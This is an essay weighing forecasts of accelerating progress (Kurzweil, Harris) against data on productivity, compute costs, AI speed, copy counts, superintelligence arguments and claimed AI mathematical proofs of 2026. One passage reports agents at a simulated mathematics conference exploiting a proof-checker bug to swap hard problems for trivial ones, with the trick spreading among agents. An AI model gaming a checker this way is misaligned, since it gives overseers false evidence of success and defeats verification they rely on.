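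But Kurzweil's curves mostly track quantities that engineers can count, such as bits, transistors and DNA letters. A thousandfold fall in the cost of reading a genome doesn't produce a thousand times as many cures. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains that when neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody knew how to reverse-engineer the brain by 2029, he answered that Moore's law and accelerating technology would remove the obstacles. That answer assumes that cheaper computing solves other kinds of problems, which is the point in dispute.

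Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a related objection in 2011, which they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more, because every closer look reveals more variation. They used this to argue that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that such an AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating one, or something equivalent built from scratch.

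In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in the book. One of those arguments, which he summarised in his 2006 response, is that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because the compressed genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. He expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

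Those twenty years ended in 2026 with neuroscience still far from that goal, so Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. They were less right about how much this would matter, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 came from training large artificial networks on huge amounts of data, which is closest to the third route, building from scratch. The brake is a better argument against Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress than against AI. If every field becomes harder as it advances, research needs ever more effort just to keep its present pace, and even more to double that pace every decade.

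Modis's main objection is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. He calculates that an exponential and the matching S-curve differ by 15% only once growth reaches 13% of the ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve, but says that new methods keep the overall trend exponential. Modis replies that the succession of methods also has a ceiling.

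Modis is too confident about where the ceiling is, though there may well be one. He argues that a technology has no serious impact on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final level, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase after that. Computing is a clear counterexample. Banks, airlines and the Apollo programme relied on computers in the 1960s, and Kurzweil estimates in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that the computation a dollar buys had grown a billionfold since then. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population, but about two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024.

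### The 25 years since the forecast

In the talk he gave at 53, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times as much progress as the whole 20th century. That period is now over. The continuous count is a less demanding test, since it requires only 67 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and a rate in 2026 about 5.7 times as high. No statistic measures progress directly, so the comparisons below use indirect measures, with rounded figures from standard sources.

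Productivity, the value of what workers produce per hour, is the broadest of them. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that American productivity had been growing by 2.4% a year since the mid-1990s and was reaching the steep part of its curve. Sixty-seven years at 2.4% would have multiplied output per hour by 4.9. Data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show growth of roughly 2% a year since 2001, enough to multiply it by about 1.6 over 25 years. By this measure, those 25 years produced roughly 21 years of progress at the earlier rate.

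He made an even clearer prediction about the economy, that its underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. If growth had started at the 3.5% he gave as the Federal Reserve's speed limit, it would have reached about 20% a year by 2025. Instead, it has averaged a little over 2%. He had also called it utterly unrealistic for social security planners to assume growth as low as 3.5% for the next fifty years, but so far even that assumption looks too high.

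Productivity statistics miss a lot. Kurzweil objected that they understate improvements in quality, by perhaps one percentage point a year, and they barely count free services such as online maps. But a constant error of one point would affect the periods before and after 2001 equally, so it hardly changes the comparison. For the forecast to hold, the unmeasured gains would have had to grow to more than ten points a year. Productivity gains also lag behind inventions, sometimes by decades, so the statistics can't capture the eventual value of recent discoveries.

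Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy failed by a wide margin. He wrote in the essay that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within ten years. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79.0 in 2024, or about a month per year. Worldwide, the UN's estimate rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, or about 106 days per year. That is close to the "over a hundred days a year" that he gave in his talk as the current pace, so the gains continued without accelerating. But life expectancy is a poor measure of technology in general, because it depends heavily on poverty, smoking, obesity and drug overdoses, and a new treatment affects it only after trials and wide use.

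Computing cost is the measure most favourable to Kurzweil, and progress there has also been slower than he expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2022 that the performance of graphics processors per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate it would improve a thousandfold in 25 years, compared with 34 millionfold if it doubled every year. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Per dollar, Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card of late 2022 fell short of that by a factor of about 400 in standard arithmetic and about 25 in the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks. These figures leave out gains in software, which have made AI much cheaper to train and run.

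A thousandfold improvement in computing is still enormous, and it is the best evidence against inferring equally fast progress in technology generally from progress in computing. Output per hour rose by some 60% while computing became about a thousand times cheaper. Anyone who expects the next thousandfold improvement to raise output per hour much more has to explain what has changed.

The obvious candidate is AI that can do research, and Kurzweil's record on AI is better. He predicted in 2001 that computers would be able to read and model written documents by the second decade of the century, and language models did something like that by the end of that decade or soon after. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, finds his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, thought-provoking but overly idealistic. Kurzweil has kept his old dates. *Machines of Loving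 Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his forecasts that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. In a June 2024 interview with The Guardian, he put the increase by 2045 at a millionfold.

AI could still accelerate progress. But if the rate of progress is now about what it was in 2000, and it doubled every ten years starting in 2026, the century's total would be only about 2,400 years. Reaching 20,000 by 2100 would require the rate to double about every 6.7 years, starting immediately.

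## How much thinking AI could do: speed and number of copies

An AI could do more thinking than people by thinking faster or by running as many copies at once. Harris's figure of 20,000 years in a week comes entirely from speed. The estimates that AI researchers published in 2025 and 2026 depend mostly on the number of copies and have better evidence behind them.

### A million weeks in one

An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would do a million weeks of thinking in one week. That is about 19,200 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000. At the same speed, his six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of thinking. A machine that replaced a team of ten at this speed would do the work of ten million people, which would only match the total labour of the world's existing researchers, but it could pursue a single line of thought much faster than they can.

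In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. He writes that one running a million times as fast as a human mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

Speed has the greatest advantage over numbers when each step depends on the one before. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years, mostly alone, on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. 2,500 mathematicians could not have done the same work in a day, because nobody knew what the later steps would be until the earlier ones had succeeded or failed. A copy of Wiles running a million times faster would have needed less than four minutes. A single fast mind also saves the time people spend explaining their work to colleagues and training successors.

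It is unclear how many problems need a chain of thought thousands of years long. Modern science is only about 400 years old, so no chain of discoveries within it can have taken longer than that, even counting the waits for new instruments. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human would do 400 years of thinking in three and a half hours. To think without a break for 19,200 years, an AI would also have to keep track of its work, which would require continual learning, robust planning and the ability to do very long tasks. Genewein and colleagues list all of these among the weaknesses of today's models.

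### Where the million comes from

Like Harris, Bostrom compares electronic and biological circuits, and his book gives figures. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Yudkowsky, in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, used the fastest known neurons, which fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that it is physically possible for a brain to compute a million times faster than ours, which would let it do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

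But these ratios compare individual components, so they don't show how much faster AI could think. In one clock cycle, a circuit does something simple, such as part of a multiplication, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires. The brain also has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time. People can recognise a face in under half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred firings in a row, so the brain must do most of that work in parallel. A chip has far fewer working parts and has to reuse each of them many times, which cancels much of its speed advantage.

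Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 10¹⁵ operations a second as the computing power of a human brain, but warns that the true figure is hard to determine. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about that many. Its clock is nearly ten million times faster than Bostrom's figure for neurons, yet on this estimate the chip could run one human-like mind at roughly human speed. Running that mind a million times faster would take almost nine times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had for running its models in 2025. On the same chips, running minds faster therefore means running fewer of them. Hardware that can run 100,000 minds at human speed can run one mind at most 100,000 times faster, and usually the speedup is much smaller.

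The "much less" comes from how language models work. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally have to finish one before starting the next. For each token, the chips must read the parameters in use (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) from memory. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters at a time. Suppose a model uses 100 billion, at one byte each, and runs on eight H100 chips, which together can read about 27 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes nearly four milliseconds, or about seven million clock cycles on each chip, so the model can write at most about 270 tokens a second in any one conversation.

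Chips can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many conversations at the same time, so the same eight chips can run dozens of copies, each almost as fast as one running alone. Engineers can speed up a single copy, for example by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the large one to check, but current hardware is clearly better suited to running many copies than to running one very fast.

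None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who was writing about what is physically possible. A computer with its own fast circuit for every synapse would avoid most of these delays. Harris made a stronger claim by treating a millionfold speed-up as a consequence of being electronic.

### How fast AI systems worked in 2026

The measured advantage in speed is far smaller. *EpiBench* (2026) tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, on research work that involves both images and text. Experts with PhDs needed about 39 hours to complete the benchmark, while the models took 7 to 26 hours. That makes the models 1.5 to 5.3 times faster, but some had low success rates, so the comparison overstates their advantage.

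One of the models, Kimi-K2.5, wrote 1.87 million tokens in just under 16 hours, or about 33 a second. Epoch AI estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. Kimi-K2.5 wrote at roughly four times that speed, but it finished only 2.5 times as fast as the experts.

The table converts writing speed into working speed, on the assumption that an AI has to write 500,000 tokens (a figure explained below) to do what a researcher does in eight hours. It excludes time spent waiting for programs to run.

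| Tokens per second | Example | Time for one researcher-day of work | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Kimi-K2.5 on *EpiBench* | 4.2 hours | 1.9 times |
| 270 | The eight-chip example above | 31 minutes | 16 times |
| 3,000 | The rate that the chip maker Cerebras advertised in 2025 for one of OpenAI's open models | 2.8 minutes | About 170 times |
| 17 million | Harris's machine | 0.03 seconds | A million times |

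An AI could also work nights, weekends and holidays, which would give it nearly five times the hours of someone who works 1,800 hours a year. Even with those extra hours included, the Cerebras figure is less than a thousand times human speed, and it came from a model that was much smaller than the leading ones.

Companies already get more work done by running agents side by side. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of the company's internal users were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents at once. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June the ratio was below one.

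These figures count the hours that agents ran, which may be more or less than the hours people would have needed for the same work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An agent that can write a day's worth of text in half an hour still has to wait when it needs an answer from a person.

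### Twenty million AI researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They reckon that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher-day. The number of researchers is then

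10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million. Allowing the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The central figure exceeds the world's 12 million human researchers, and even the lowest is far above the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research ability will need about as much computing power as today's systems. That could easily be wrong, because developers often make models more capable by making them larger or letting them reason for longer. If an expert-level AI needed a hundred times as much computing power for a day's work, OpenAI could run 200,000 of them. It would also have to stop serving its customers, since the 10¹³ tokens use all the computing power it has for running models.

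The method comes from Epoch AI, whose own central estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its chips and separately from the number of ChatGPT messages, and settled on about 19 trillion. It was much less sure how many tokens equal a person's working day. Counting the words people think gives 240,000 tokens per day, which implies 80 million workers. Counting what GPT-5 wrote on software tasks of known length gives between 800,000 and 8 million tokens per day, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. A third method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

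*EpiBench* allows a rough check on the 500,000 tokens. Kimi-K2.5 wrote its 1.87 million tokens on tasks that took the experts nearly five working days, or about 380,000 tokens per day of expert work. The two figures are close, but neither shows how many tokens an AI would need to match an expert, because a model can write 500,000 tokens and still fail. Kimi-K2.5 also read 19 tokens for every one it wrote, and reading takes computing power too.

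Epoch AI stresses that its digital workers can do only the tasks that AI can already perform, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees. Spending at OpenAI suggests that the difference between a digital worker and an employee is large. By mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. In 2025 Epoch estimated that GPT-5 cost between $1 and $10 to do a task that takes a person an hour. At those rates, $600 would buy 60 to 600 hours of work a day, the equivalent of 7 to 75 extra colleagues for the median researcher.

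OpenAI claims much less than that. It says agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Newer models may well cost more per task than GPT-5 did, which would explain part of the gap. The rest presumably reflects work agents did badly, work nobody would have paid a person to do, and the time people need to check the results.

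### Tenfold growth a year

The number of AIs doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. A company can put twenty times as many copies of an AI on a project within hours by taking chips from other work, whereas a human researcher needs years of training. The total number of copies is limited by effective compute, which is the available computing power adjusted for improvements in software. A model that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles the effective compute of the chips it runs on.

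Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three growth rates (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) and round down.

| Factor | Growth per year | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times, over six decades | Limits on moving data between chips and memory; slow manufacturing |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times, over about a decade | Revenue that doesn't cover the cost; shortages of energy, chips and sites |
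| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times, over about a decade; one recent estimate says 6 | Improvements that get harder to find |

Regulation or a public backlash after accidents could slow all three. They consider tenfold conservative because most published estimates are higher, but warn that errors in the three factors compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth in the number of AIs at roughly 25-fold a year.

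Ten years at the tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI that runs today, there could be more copies than there are people. Spending growth will probably be the first of the three factors to slow, since spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

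The number of AI researchers could grow more slowly than effective compute if better models need more computing power per copy, or if companies use much of the new capacity for training or simulations. The number could also grow faster. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. They argue that efficiency gains alone could multiply an automated workforce by a hundred within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

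These trends allow an estimate of how soon AI could do 10,000 years of the world's research labour, which is about 120 billion researcher-years at the 2023 scale. None of the sources makes this estimate. It starts from 20 million AI researchers, each doing one researcher-year of work a year.

| Growth in the number of AI researchers | Time to do 120 billion researcher-years |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 years |
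| Fourfold a year | 6.5 years |
| Tenfold a year | 4.1 years |

Starting with 2 million AI researchers would add only a year to the last figure, so the size of the workforce today matters much less than whether its growth continues. Four years of tenfold growth would require spending on hardware to rise 39-fold. Epoch AI says OpenAI was spending $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, and a 39-fold rise would bring that to about $500 billion a year.

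If existing trends lasted and AI systems matched human researchers at similar running costs, AI would do tens of thousands of years of research labour within a decade. That would not necessarily produce as much progress, because the 200 billion AI researchers that would exist after four years would each need useful work to do.

### What another copy adds

According to Genewein and colleagues, human organisations gain from size because their members can work in parallel and because they differ from one another, so some can specialise and notice what others miss. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but it is an open research question whether they can also provide that variety.

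If every copy makes the same mistake, asking more of them doesn't help. Suppose *N* copies each estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 million copies are worth ten independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.01, they are worth a hundred. This limit applies to copies that answer the same question. Twenty million copies that each test a different chemical compound in a simulation don't need independent opinions to be useful.

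Language models also repeat ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. The model is now old, and better prompts or different background reading might have produced more variety. Still, anyone who counts each of 20 million copies as a full researcher assumes that this problem has mostly gone away.

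More attempts help most when a computer can check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, where a bug counted as fixed if any attempt worked. So 250 times as many attempts produced 3.5 times as many fixes. Where no automatic check existed, the usual ways of choosing the best answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Automatic checks exist for formal proofs in mathematics and for much of programming, but not for deciding which scientific questions are worth asking.

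Teams of AI agents have had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared teams with single agents. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team under a coordinating agent did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Adding agents therefore failed on the kind of problem where serial speed would help most.

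Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, who used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

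If the discovery were real, it would be an advantage that the trick spread so quickly. A human scientist who learns a new technique has to teach it to everyone else, whereas developers can copy an AI along with everything in its memory. They could also train different copies as specialists and run as many of each as a project needs. In today's groups of agents, though, specialisation often means giving the same general model different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues say the gains often come from parallel work rather than specialisation.

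Chan and colleagues expect a larger workforce to help despite duplicated effort. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is a good reason to think the first few multiples of the human workforce would help, but it is weak evidence about the ten-thousandth. They also note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, counting copies overstates what a mediocre AI could do and understates what a brilliant one could.

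## Whether minds far better than human ones are possible

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Such a mind could do things that people realistically could not, even with far more time and many more colleagues.

Harris's claim about work doesn't require minds far better than human ones, but claims about progress may, because extra thinking helps little if none of it leads to the right idea.

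### What better judgement is worth

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and at each step a mathematician sees ten plausible ways to continue. If she finds out whether she was right only at the end, she may have to try 10²⁰ sequences. A mathematician who could rule out five of the ten options at a glance would face only 5²⁰, about a million times fewer. Judgement that halves the options at each step would therefore speed up the search as much as thinking a million times faster, or a trillion times faster if the proof took 40 steps.

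The advantage almost disappears if each mistake shows up immediately. The first mathematician then needs at most 200 attempts, and the second needs at most 100. Better judgement is therefore most valuable on problems where people discover their errors late.

Chess programs show that a machine can have better judgement as well as more speed. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. But the network learned from positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had scored by searching through possible continuations. The network's judgement therefore depended on a large amount of ordinary calculation, so speed and quality are less separate in practice than in Bostrom's definition.

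### Reasons to expect much room above humans

The best-known argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated some six to eight million years ago, and their DNA differs at only about 1.2% of the positions that can be matched up. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have built nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Yudkowsky and others argue that if a modest biological change made that much difference, another might too. Bostrom adds that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one soon after they became able to.

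The comparison overstates the role of the individual brain. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, more than 95% of them without farming. People with brains much like ours made stone tools for thousands of generations, so most of the gap in technology comes from knowledge that accumulated later. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about as good as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but about twice as good at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone.

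Humans may therefore have crossed a threshold beyond which each generation could build on the last. Crossing it would have had enormous effects, but it can happen only once. The chimpanzee comparison can't show whether there are other thresholds above us.

The physical limits on brains are a simpler reason to expect some room for improvement on human minds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is a fifth of the body's energy use at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Evolution also selected brains for survival and reproduction, and an aptitude for subjects like quantum mechanics gave little reproductive advantage. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, and engineers can rebuild it every few years.

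Removing those limits might bring smaller gains than one would expect from the numbers. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found in a 2015 review that brain volume has a correlation of only 0.24 with intelligence test scores, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. How a brain is organised matters more than its size, and nobody knows how much that organisation could be improved.

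Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory and better memorisation, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. Most of these increase the amount of thinking rather than its quality. Larger working memory and shared experience are the most likely to improve quality. A mind that could keep a thousand interacting parts of a cell in working memory might notice connections that a biologist relying on notes would miss.

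Copies of one AI can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their parameters. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 40 years sees perhaps 180,000 people. A thousand copies working at the same rate would see that many people in nine days, and every copy could learn from every case. Medical researchers already get part of this benefit by analysing pooled records, but no doctor can draw on all those cases when seeing a new patient.

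Having so much capacity may be a disadvantage. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues summarise, thinks that people form deep models and abstractions because they can exchange information only slowly. A machine that can take in everything may never need to find short explanations. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, although it is unclear whether that is enough.

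### Universal AI

Mathematicians have also described the best possible learner. The theory, called universal AI, is mainly the work of Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. Its ideal agent, AIXI, starts by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 30-bit one. AIXI then observes, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when it expects to benefit from what it would learn.

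No other agent can achieve a higher Legg–Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable tasks. AIXI's method of prediction also learns from remarkably little data. For a sequence of zeros and ones produced by a process that takes *K* bits to describe, its squared errors in estimating the probabilities add up, on average, to at most

(ln 2 ÷ 2) × *K* ≈ 0.35 *K*,

however long the sequence continues. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 350.

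AIXI can't be built, because no computer can carry out the full calculation. Approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. Genewein and colleagues add that the original theory gives the agent no way to represent itself as part of the world, though later work addresses this. They also say that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of success in ours.

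They think the theory gives some support to the idea that today's methods could go well beyond the human level, because training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's method. But they say these arguments are not complete or conclusive. The theory also doesn't place humans on the scale, so it can't show how far they are from the best mind that could actually be built.

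### Deutsch's argument that humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind can be better than ours in kind. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any mind. People can follow any program, with paper or a computer to help them. Deutsch also holds that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand explanations of anything that can be explained. An AI could therefore surpass us only in speed and memory, and people could use computers to get more of both.

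The argument from universality is weakest where it infers that people can understand whatever they can follow step by step. Someone who carried out every instruction of a chess program by hand would play excellent moves without knowing why they were good. Universality also allows large differences in ability, just as one chess player may beat another every time even though both can make every legal move.

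Deutsch could reply that the better player only has better ideas, which the other player could learn. That is plausible, and a good reason to doubt that AI will produce science people can never understand. But it puts little limit on how far ahead AI could get. If AI finds ideas in a week that people need centuries to learn, people will be behind for centuries.

### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

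François Chollet objects in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A human brain suits a human body and upbringing, and would be of little use to an octopus. He argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. He also points out that most people with exceptionally high IQs make no exceptional discoveries, and concludes that something other than intelligence must be limiting them.

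Yudkowsky replied that same year that the theorem is irrelevant, because nearly all the possible worlds it averages over are random noise. Our world has regularities, and one mind can be better than another at finding them. Culture doesn't fully explain human abilities, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned engineering. An AI would not have to recreate our culture, because language models start by learning from a large part of what people have written.

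Chollet's point about environment is stronger for science than for chess. A very intelligent person in 1600 could not have discovered the structure of DNA, because the instruments did not exist. An AI would have today's instruments but, like human scientists, would have to wait for any that don't exist yet.

His definition of intelligence as learning efficiency also implies a ceiling, because no learner can extract more from its data than the data contain. Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that humans may already be near the maximum at some tasks, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into intuition and judgement. He thinks AI's biggest advantages may always be memory and speed. He observes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but would sound like any clever person when deciding where to get lunch.

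There is some evidence that minds far better than human ones are possible. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while leading language models learn from more than ten trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing and touching, and evolution gave them a head start, so the true gap is smaller. Still, today's AI has become very capable without matching people at learning from little data, so this kind of efficiency isn't necessary for great ability. It remains an open question whether anything could learn from little data much better than people do.

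### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Bengio wrote the blog post *Superintelligence* in response to a newspaper article in which the former Google executive Mo Gawdat predicted 20,000 years of progress in the next century. Bengio wrote that such forecasts have no scientific basis. He was confident that people could build AIs smarter than themselves, but not wildly smarter, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If solving a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more parts in the same time.

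Prediction has a similar limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. The gain would be smaller for weather, because errors at small scales grow faster.

These limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us. But they mostly concern worst cases and exact answers, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do far better in practice. In standard mathematical models, finding the shape a protein folds into is one of these intractable problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. Engineers can also control some systems that they can't predict for long, such as unstable fighter aircraft, by correcting them many times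 a second.

Nobody knows exactly where the limits are, either. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how slow any algorithm must be on certain problems. Genewein and colleagues call this and a similar result from Claude candidate refutations. If either is correct, some problems are easier than most computer scientists thought, although they could still be far too hard to solve at large sizes.

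### The mathematical results of late 2026

Mathematics provided the most impressive evidence of AI's ability in 2026. Most of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. The table shows the state of the results at the end of November.

| Result | Announced | Proof for computers | Proof for people |
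|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Complete | Published, but differs from the Lean proof |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | For many of them | Published |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | About a million lines | 1,147 pages, unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | 17 million lines, later about 76,000 | Incomplete |
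| Navier–Stokes equations, without a force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | A numerical certificate is missing | 79 pages |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The result would count because the official problem allows an outside force. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reports rumours about the proof's origin, which OpenAI denies.

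Alpöge and Buckmaster claim the stronger result that a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. Nobody outside their team had checked it by about 22 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The 722 manuscripts are harder to judge as a group. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and found them internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand them. His check can't show that each proof matches its manuscript, which was the problem with Navier–Stokes. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

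The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had by far the most thorough checks. The hypothesis is, in effect, that prime numbers deviate as little as possible from the formula that estimates how many there are. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as 175,187 files of code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted.

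Several separately written programs also checked the logic, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These checks matter because an AI agent at the simulated mathematics conference had learned to cheat by exploiting a bug in the proof checker. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran their own checks and found no errors. The proof could be wrong only through an unlikely combination of faults.

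It is hard to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for mathematicians still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

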